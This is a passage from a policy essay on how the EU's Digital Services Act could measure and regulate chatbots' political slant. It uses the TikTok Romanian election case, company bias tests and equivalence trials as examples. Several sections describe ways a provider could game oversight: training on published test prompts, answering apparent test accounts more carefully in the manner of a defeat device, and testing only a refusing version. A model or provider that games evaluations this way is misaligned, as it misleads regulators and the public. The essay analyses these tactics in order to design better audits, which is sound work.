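
The loop depends on companies taking criticism seriously, but Jóźwiak (2025), in *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, reports that companies did not consult civil society widely for their first assessments, and that auditors often cited the Commission's open investigations as a reason to skip the most disputed duties. Campaign groups also differ greatly in money and staff. If landlords can pay for ten studies and tenants for one, the loop may pass discretion to the landlords. Eder would make consultation compulsory and use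 independent councils to make it fairer, which could reduce this imbalance but probably not remove it.

The dispute is partly an old one about rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. In 1992 the legal economist Louis Kaplow described the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while an enforcer or a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are most useful when the same situation comes up often.

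A rule for chatbots could say that neither side of a policy debate may come first in more than 52% of answers. The provider would know what to do, and an official could not easily treat one company more harshly than another. But the provider could obey the rule and still give the case against a rent cap twice as many words as the case for it. A general duty to avoid undue influence would cover that trick and ones nobody has thought of yet. However, a cautious provider, unsure what the duty means, might stop its chatbot from discussing rents at all.

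EFF, an American digital-rights group, accepts that services differ too much to be treated identically, but warns that regulators could stretch vague categories to cover whatever is politically pressing. It recommends that companies and regulators agree on benchmarks with the help of civil-society experts.

According to Jóźwiak in *The DSA’s Systemic Risk Framework*, experts at a March 2025 workshop discussed a way to combine the two approaches. "Systemic risk" would keep a broad meaning when researchers ask companies for data, but would have a narrower meaning, with benchmarks, when companies assess their own risks. Many participants still preferred a broad meaning throughout, because early benchmarks might leave out important harms. Using both meanings seems sensible for diffuse harms, because researchers need room to look for unfamiliar harms and companies facing fines need to know in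 advance what the law expects.

### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

The Commission's best-known election case shows these choices in practice. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Romanian intelligence services reported that Russian influence operations had manipulated social media in his favour. On 6 December the country's constitutional court annulled the result under Romanian electoral law, not the DSA, as Albert explains in *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024).

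The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok eleven days later. The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) describes two main concerns. One was that networks of accounts could manipulate TikTok's recommendations, and the other was how TikTok handled paid political content. The Commission also wanted to know whether TikTok had allowed for the regional and linguistic features of national elections.

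The suspected breach is a failure to assess and reduce these risks properly, so the Commission does not have to show that TikTok changed a single vote, which would be very hard. Albert describes a test by the campaign group Global Witness in which TikTok's feed strongly favoured Georgescu over a rival, Elena Lasconi. It is unclear how much of this came from manipulation and how much from users who liked the videos. Albert adds that nobody can know whether stronger precautions would have changed the result.

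Investigators could use TikTok's records to recalculate its recommendations without the activity of known fake accounts and see how much of Georgescu's advantage disappeared. This would show how much those accounts affected the feed, but not how many fake accounts a diligent company may miss. TikTok has reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. Without a benchmark, that could be evidence of either good precautions or a serious problem.

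TikTok and the Commission had also defined the risk differently. EFF found that TikTok's published risk report devoted eight pages to elections and civic discourse, concentrating on misinformation. The report did not mention the manipulation of recommendations, which became a focus of the Commission's case. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, gave no opinion on how the company managed its systemic risks. According to Albert, KPMG said it needed the reasons or benchmarks behind the Commission's earlier proceedings against TikTok. The auditor was therefore waiting for the enforcer to define good risk management.

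Enforcers also have discretion over whom to investigate. Albert reports evidence of similar influence campaigns on Meta's platforms and says that Georgescu's supporters coordinated through Telegram, which did not have the same legal duties. Albert thinks the focus on TikTok shows how political decisions can shape enforcement. But TikTok's popularity in Romania was also a good reason to investigate it first.

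In October 2026, almost two years after the vote, the case was still open. Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that all other elections in Europe now contribute to the investigation. The DSA sets no deadline for the investigation.

The Commission has moved further on other harms. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from November 2026, concerns repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness or body image, which may damage users' mental health. The Commission also fined Temu over unsafe products. Jóźwiak suggested in 2025 that the Commission was starting with easier cases, where other laws define more clearly what needs protection. These cases fit the possibility that vague duties make enforcers hesitate more often than they lead them to use their discretion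 boldly. But there are too few cases to prove a pattern, and an election investigation may simply take longer.

### What good measurement leaves undecided

Air pollution shows how much would be left to decide even if researchers could measure diffuse harms well. The harm from fine particles is also diffuse, because they slightly raise the risk of death for millions of people and doctors can rarely identify who died from them. But instruments measure the particles every hour, and large studies link them to deaths. A review for the World Health Organization (WHO) found that an extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre of air is associated with about 8% more deaths.

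Suppose a country of 50 million people has 500,000 deaths a year and fine-particle air pollution averaging 10 micrograms per cubic metre. Cutting the average to 5 would reduce deaths by about 3.8%, or 19,000 a year. This estimate is far better than any available for a chatbot's effect on opinion, but it isn't enough to decide whether the legal limit should be 5. Researchers have found no level at which the harm clearly stops, so setting any limit above zero means accepting some deaths in return for cheaper heating, transport and industry.

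Governments with access to the same studies have chosen different limits. The WHO recommends an annual average of no more than 5 micrograms. The EU's limit is 25, falling to 10 in 2030. The European Parliament wanted to reach 5 by 2035, but accepted the weaker target in negotiations with national governments. The United States lowered its limit from 12 to 9 in 2024. In November 2025, after a change of president, the agency that had set the limit asked a court to strike it down.

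Good measurement still narrows these arguments. Nobody disputes that deaths are a harm, and each side can roughly see the consequences of its preferred limit. But with the rent chatbot, people disagree about whether a fall in support for the cap is a harm at all, and even a perfect trial would settle only the size of the effect.

The two limits also differ in who chose them. EU lawmakers wrote the figure into the law themselves, as Palumbo would want for political choices. In the United States, Congress told an agency to set limits "requisite to protect the public health". Industry groups argued that this gave away too much legislative power, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). American courts have therefore accepted a fairly vague instruction, although "public health" is easier to connect with evidence than "civic discourse".

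### Partisan enforcement and the demand for proof

An enforcer with wide discretion could punish slants it dislikes and ignore the rest. A government that supports the rent cap might investigate the chatbot, while one that opposes the cap might call the same answers balanced. Officials in either government could sincerely believe their decision was neutral.

*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes a dispute of this kind. At the start of the war in Gaza, Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, publicly urged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. Civil-society groups objected that this encouraged companies to suppress politically unwelcome speech. Regnier's comments about Romania could raise similar doubts. He told Romanian journalists that the Commission does not care who wins elections, but also that it would of course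 prefer a European party. A Georgescu supporter might reasonably worry that the TikTok case is biased, though these comments are not evidence that it is.

Enforcers can also use discretion to hide a political decision to do nothing. When Jóźwiak wrote in November 2025, some observers suspected the Commission of delaying DSA cases to avoid a conflict with the United States during trade talks. The Commission denied that the law was a bargaining chip. Jóźwiak argues that giving one political body sole charge of these duties was meant to strengthen enforcement, but has also made that enforcement more vulnerable to pressure.

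An independent agency might resist such pressure better, but the Meroni doctrine would limit what lawmakers could delegate to it. They would have to set precise conditions, as they did for short selling, and so make many of the political choices themselves. More simply, the regulator could publish its tests before seeing any results and apply them to slants in both directions. An official should open this case only if they would open the same case against a chatbot that favoured the cap.

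Requiring proof of harm would also restrain a partisan enforcer, but it could prevent action altogether. Griffin notes that governments often combine risk regulation with cost-benefit tests that demand extensive evidence, and that these tests have blocked many restrictions on business. The problem is worse for diffuse harms, because the provider controls the best data and would have a reason not to look for proof.

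Dropping the requirement would be unfair in a different way, since a company could pay a large fine for an effect that doesn't exist. A compromise based on the inequality p > C / H would let enforcers order a trial on a plausible suspicion but require good evidence of an effect before a ban or a large fine.

### What can courts review?

Judges can check some of an enforcer's choices much more closely than others. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusions. Judges can also check whether the Commission heard the company's side and gave adequate reasons. Under Article 81 of the DSA, they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

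If the Commission fined the rent chatbot's provider, a court could therefore ask whether 800 questions were enough to show the slant, or whether officials had ignored the provider's own experiment. Better data would give judges more to check. At the 2025 workshop, some scholars thought fines for systemic risks would be hard to defend in court with the data then available.

Courts are more reluctant to replace an authority's judgement about how much risk is acceptable. In 1998 the Council banned an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because it might make bacteria resistant to drugs that people need. Pfizer, which made it, argued that nobody had proved the danger. An EU court upheld the ban in 2002. It ruled that authorities may act before the science is conclusive, though not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that the authorities, not the court, decide how much risk is acceptable.

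A regulator could cite that judgment to defend acting on an uncertain estimate of the chatbot's effect. But in Pfizer's case, national governments had chosen to ban the antibiotic through the Council, and nobody disputed that the outcome they feared would be harmful. If the Commission decided that a one-point shift in opinion was too much and the provider answered that five points would be harmless, judges would have no objective criterion for choosing between them. They could defer to the Commission, as the court deferred to the Council, or agree with Palumbo that only the legislature can set the limit.

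## What could be measured and regulated instead of the final harm?

Rather than argue about how far a chatbot may shift opinion, lawmakers could regulate something easier to measure, such as the slant of its answers. Medical researchers call such stand-ins surrogate outcomes. For example, they may judge a heart drug by its effect on blood pressure, because waiting for heart attacks takes years. But surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

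A surrogate is therefore useful to a regulator only if improving it also reduces the harm, and if companies can't easily improve their scores without improving their products.

| Target | How to measure it | Link to effects on people | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant in answers | Grade many answers for balance | Plausible, but of unknown size on most topics | Train the model on the test questions |
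| Factual accuracy | Compare answers with an answer key | Strong for voting dates and rules, weak for opinions | Avoid difficult questions |
| Persuasive capability | Tell the model to persuade people, then survey them | Shows what the model could do, not what it usually does | Test a version that refuses to persuade |
| Disclosure | Check whether users see the information | Mixed evidence that warnings reduce influence | Put the notice where few people read it |
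| Company process | Audit the company's tests, records and decisions | Indirect | Produce the paperwork and leave the product as it is |

### The companies' own tests for slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did.

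OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT answers and estimated that fewer than 0.01% showed any sign of political bias. The sample included answers about unrelated subjects such as recipes and computer code. If one answer in 200 concerned an election, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 2% of election answers were biased. The test also left out answers that rely on web search, which are the ones the DSA most clearly covers.

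Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers in each pair had similar depth, effort and evidence. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all six.

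Pairing would expose a chatbot that writes three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. But the rent chatbot could pass both companies' tests, because each of its answers covers both sides and it might write equally good essays for and against the cap on request.

The choice of grader also affects the results. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Consistent graders can still share a mistake or apply a standard that many people would reject. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer was noticeably more persuasive, or was polite but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked those pairs as uneven. A regulator who adopted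 either grader would also adopt its standard of fairness, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

Andrew Hall and two co-authors instead measured slant by asking users, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the instructions made many models more neutral in a way that more users trusted. Users' perceptions are a good guide to whether people will accept a chatbot as fair, but they are less useful for detecting the rent chatbot's slant, which no user could notice from one conversation.

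Anthropic published its even-handedness test so that others could repeat and improve it, but a company could also train its model on the published prompts. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic's newest models scored 99% in October 2026. A test on which every model scores 99% can't show which one is fairer. A regulator could publish the method but keep the questions secret and write new ones for each round.

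### Auditing answers in people's own accounts

Two tests from the 2026 midterms gave very different impressions of how partisan chatbots are. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface and that the results didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

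Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, CITP, a research centre at Princeton University, recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to ask ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. It asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not given the memory setting.

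The researchers repeated questions because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory were also 0.10 SD closer to the user's party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

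CITP calls these figures preliminary. The audit was small, the participants were volunteers who asked the researchers' questions instead of their own, and the two AI judges could miss the same things. Even so, the design detected something that a test of a blank account would miss. If memory moves answers slightly towards each user's own party, the average slant could be zero while Democrats and Republicans receive increasingly different information.

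Testing real accounts also makes cheating harder. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A chatbot provider could give careful answers to new accounts that ask many political questions. Imitating users costs less than testing real accounts. *AI Pandering* (2026), for example, tested ChatGPT and Grok with AI-run personas of different political views. But new personas lack the years of stored conversations that real accounts may have.

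### Why slant is not yet an effect on opinion

The 0.10 SD in the Princeton audit describes differences between texts, so it isn't comparable with the 0.034 SD that Kalla found for covert persuasion, which describes differences between people's attitudes. The audit didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's vote. A Democrat who reads a slightly more Democratic answer may become more certain or may not change at all. The same answer might have a larger effect on someone undecided.

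Slanted answers also aren't always misleading. If most of the evidence on a question favours one side, an accurate answer will too, and forcing the chatbot to give both sides equal weight would leave users worse informed.

Researchers could connect the two measurements with an experiment. Suppose they randomly assign people who ask about the rent cap to see either the case against it or the case for it first. If seeing the case against it first turns 4 more people in 100 against the cap, they would need about 2,500 people per group to detect the effect. The actual chatbot's slant changes the order for only one asker in twenty, so its average effect would be 0.2 percentage points. Detecting that directly, by comparing the chatbot with a balanced one, would take about 980,000 people per group.

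The regulator could then monitor the slant with little effort by counting answers, and use the experiment to estimate the effect on opinion from that count. The estimate would apply only to the order of arguments on that topic. Emphasis of the kind found in the Princeton audit would be harder to vary in a controlled way. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment if the chatbot's answers changed substantially.

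### Accuracy, persuasive capability and disclosure

Accuracy is easiest to test on questions with a definite answer, such as when polls close. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong just before the midterms.

The link between inaccurate answers and harm is fairly direct for election deadlines, because someone who believes a false deadline may lose their vote. The link is much weaker when a model influences people's opinions. In the large persuasion trials, telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Accurate answers can also mislead by leaving things out.

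A provider could also raise its accuracy by avoiding questions. Suppose one chatbot answers 50 of 100 voting questions, all correctly, and another answers all 100 and gets 90 right. The first has perfect accuracy but leaves 50 people without an answer, while the second helps 90 people and misleads 10. A rule should count omissions as well as errors. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, although accuracy had improved.

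Researchers can measure persuasive capability by repeating the survey experiments in which a chatbot tries to change people's minds. A high score shows what a campaign or a dishonest provider could do with the model. It is weak evidence about ordinary use, since one open conversation in Kalla's study had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. A limit on capability could also penalise a model for explaining things clearly, which is as useful for teaching as for propaganda.

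Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of how well a version of the model with reduced safety training can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The choice of version matters because a model that refuses to take part would score low however capable it was, so a company could get a low score by testing only the version that refuses. Because the campaign was simulated, the score doesn't measure whether a real campaign would change anyone's mind.

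Disclosure is easy to check, but it may not protect users much. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a chatbot was as persuasive when it presented itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. A warning about political bias reduced persuasion in the trial on economic topics, but a provider could show everyone a mild version all the time until people stopped reading it. Disclosure to researchers may achieve more. If a provider had to publish the hidden instructions it gives its model on political questions, outsiders could test the effect of each one, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok.

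### Regulating what the company does

A regulator could also require a procedure. Before each release, the rent chatbot's provider might have to ask its model neutral questions about major policy debates, count how often each side comes first, publish the results and correct large imbalances. This would cost little, and officials could enforce it without deciding whether a rent cap is a good idea.

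For *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, Marsh (2024) consulted experts, mostly from civil-society groups, about possible breaches of the DSA. They disagreed about whether particular cases were systemic risks, partly because some wanted evidence of an effect outside the platform and others thought that was unrealistic. They often found it easier to agree that a company had failed to take a simple precaution. Alternating the order of arguments is one such precaution.

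Marsh also warns that a company may concentrate on a metric and neglect the risk it is supposed to represent. The provider, for example, could perfect the order of its arguments and still use warmer language for one side. Marsh adds that easily measured risks may draw attention away from more serious ones. However, companies can commit to fixed metrics in advance, which makes it easier to spot a company that changes its method to get a better result.

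A good procedure doesn't guarantee a small effect. To find out whether the precautions work, someone has to measure people's opinions.

### A compulsory trial

Suppose the law requires the rent chatbot's provider to show that the chatbot's slant has little effect. The provider invites users to take part in research, and those who agree fill in a questionnaire that covers many issues, so that it doesn't draw attention to rents. When a participant first asks about the cap, a computer randomly assigns them the current version of the chatbot or a balanced one. An independent panel of researchers later surveys both groups. The provider passes if it shows that the groups' answers differ by less than a margin set in advance.

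The appropriate test is an equivalence test, which assumes that the effect is at least as large as the margin and requires the provider to produce enough evidence to reject that assumption. An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable because it assumes there is no effect, so a provider could pass by recruiting too few people to detect one.

In the usual version, researchers run two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out an effect above the margin, +Δ, and the other to rule out one below −Δ. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. If the true effect equals the margin, the provider has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck.

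For an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / Δ² ≈ 17.1 / Δ²

people, with Δ in SDs. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level and the 1.28 from the 80% chance, which allows a 10% risk of failing at each end.

| Margin | On the 0–100 rent scale (SD 25) | People per group | If earlier answers explain 75% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 1.25 points | 6,900 | 1,700 |
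| 0.02 SD | 0.5 points | 43,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.25 points | 171,000 | 43,000 |

With 6,900 people per group and an estimated effect of 0.01 SD, the 90% interval would run from about −0.02 to +0.04. That is within the 0.05 margin, so the provider would pass. With 1,000 per group, the interval would extend 0.07 SD on either side of the estimate, so the provider would fail even if both groups had the same average answer. The provider therefore has a reason to run a large trial.

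A small but real effect makes the trial harder to pass. If the true effect is 0.02 SD and the margin is 0.05 SD, a trial with 6,900 participants per group has only about a 54% chance of passing. The provider would need about 13,700 per group to raise that chance to 80%.

Testing many topics creates a similar problem. If a provider's chatbot were perfectly balanced and had an 80% chance of passing on each of 20 unrelated topics, it would have only about a 1% chance of passing on all of them. Raising that overall chance to 80% would take roughly 14,000 people per group on each topic. A regulator would do better to choose a few topics at short notice, so that the provider can't prepare for them.

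### Consent, cost and the margin

The provider would have to run the trial, but users could decline to take part. The ethical objection is weaker than in the Reddit experiment because participants would have consented, and because the provider already gives everyone the slanted version and the trial would give half of them a balanced one. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that long trials raise privacy concerns, lose participants and may change how people use a chatbot, because they know researchers are recording their conversations. A provider could reduce the intrusion by giving the panel only each person's assigned version and survey answers, not transcripts.

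If one in twenty of the 2 million people who ask about the cap took part, the trial would have 100,000 participants. That is more than enough for a margin of 0.05 SD, which needs about 13,700 people in total. A margin of 0.01 SD needs 343,000, or about 86,000 if earlier answers are as informative as in the table. At £10 per participant, the trial would cost from £137,000 for the wider margin to £3.4 million for the narrower one without using earlier answers. A large provider could afford either, but a start-up might not be able to, so lawmakers might limit the duty to services with many users.

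Statisticians can calculate how large a shift each margin allows, but someone has to decide how large a shift is acceptable. On a yes-or-no question about the cap, where the SD is about 50 points, a margin of 0.05 SD allows a shift of 2.5 percentage points, or 50,000 of the 2 million people who asked. That is enough to reverse a close referendum. A margin of 0.01 SD would allow a shift of 10,000 people. Kalla's covert chatbot, with its average effect of 0.034 SD, would have fallen within the wider margin.

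This is the kind of political choice that Palumbo wants legislatures to make. They could set a narrow margin for the weeks before a vote and a wider one at other times.

### How a provider could pass a bad product

Careless mistakes in a trial tend to make the two groups look alike. This normally makes it harder for researchers to find an effect, but in an equivalence trial it helps the provider pass. Suppose the true effect is 1.5 points and the margin is 1.25. If a technical fault gives the current version to 30% of the people who should have the balanced one, the measured effect shrinks to 1.05 points, and a large enough trial will pass. The panel would therefore have to check which version people actually received.

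The provider could also hide an effect by comparing the current version with a "balanced" version that has the same slant. The difference would then be zero, so the panel should test both versions' answers before the trial begins. Badly worded survey questions would also help the provider, because they add random variation. This increases the SD, so any effect looks smaller when researchers divide by it. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting the margin in points on a particular set of questions.

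Including people who never ask about rents would also dilute the effect, perhaps enough to bring it within the margin.

Even an honestly run trial would miss some effects. It can't detect a slant that both versions share, and conversations between participants could hide part of the difference between the versions. An eight-week trial can't establish the effects after five years. The average may stay within the margin while polarization grows, so lawmakers who care about polarization would need a separate margin for it. Passing a trial about rents also wouldn't show that the chatbot is harmless on immigration.

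### Access to company data

Researchers could learn a lot without a new trial if they had access to providers' records. According to CITP, survey estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. A provider can count election-related conversations directly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

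Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share of conversations about elections or voting rose above 5% on Election Day. People were much more likely to ask for help choosing in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. This suggests that a regulator with a limited budget should test questions about ballot measures, such as a rent cap, before questions about presidential candidates. But Anthropic chose what to count and publish, and other providers may publish nothing.

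Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data from the largest services. Article 40(12) lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, collect whatever is publicly accessible on a service's interface. This is more useful for social networks than for chatbots, whose conversations are private. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by national regulators request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's countermeasures are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's designation brings OpenAI under these rules.

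AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI Overviews undermine media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. Company records suit this question well, because Google can record whether someone clicked on a link. They are less useful for studying the rent chatbot, since its provider has no record of what users think about the cap after they close the app.

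Vetted researchers could still ask the rent chatbot's provider how many people asked about the cap, how often each side came first, and what its own product experiments found. Under Article 40(5), a company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers therefore can't use a data request to get results from a randomised trial that nobody has run. The data may also be wrong. Marsh reports concerns about the accuracy of metrics that platforms supply, and describes user surveys as an important but expensive alternative.

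### A standing public panel

Researchers could recruit a permanent panel of several thousand people who agree to share some of their chatbot conversations and answer the same questions about politics and trust every few months. Mitchell and colleagues call for data that link conversations to measurements of how people change over time. The Princeton browser extension audit shows that part of this is feasible. Participants could read every answer before sharing it and hide anything personal, and software removed sensitive information.

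Commercial panels already exist. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* draws on more than 150 million real conversations and estimates that in August people sent about 40,000 prompts a week about the midterms. Evertune sells this kind of information to companies that want to know how chatbots describe them. A public panel would be open to independent researchers, and its managers could ask members their opinions as well as record their prompts.

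The panel would have to start before a chatbot changed, because nobody can go back and record what people thought earlier. Continuous records of models' behaviour matter too. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found that models' behaviour varied over the campaign and that their answers were sensitive to demographic details in the prompt. Analysing such records takes time. Researchers studying chatbots' election answers said it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

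A panel would also be too small to measure most single-topic effects. If it had 50,000 members and 4% of them asked about the rent cap, researchers would have 2,000 people to study, or 1,000 per version. They could reliably detect a difference of about 3.1 points on the rent scale, or 1.6 points if members' earlier answers predicted their later ones well, so they would probably miss a one-point effect. They could study questions that involve many more members, such as whether people who use a chatbot every day lose trust in newspapers. If providers also released major updates to randomly chosen users first, some panel members would get each update early by chance, and researchers could compare them with the other members without organising a separate trial.
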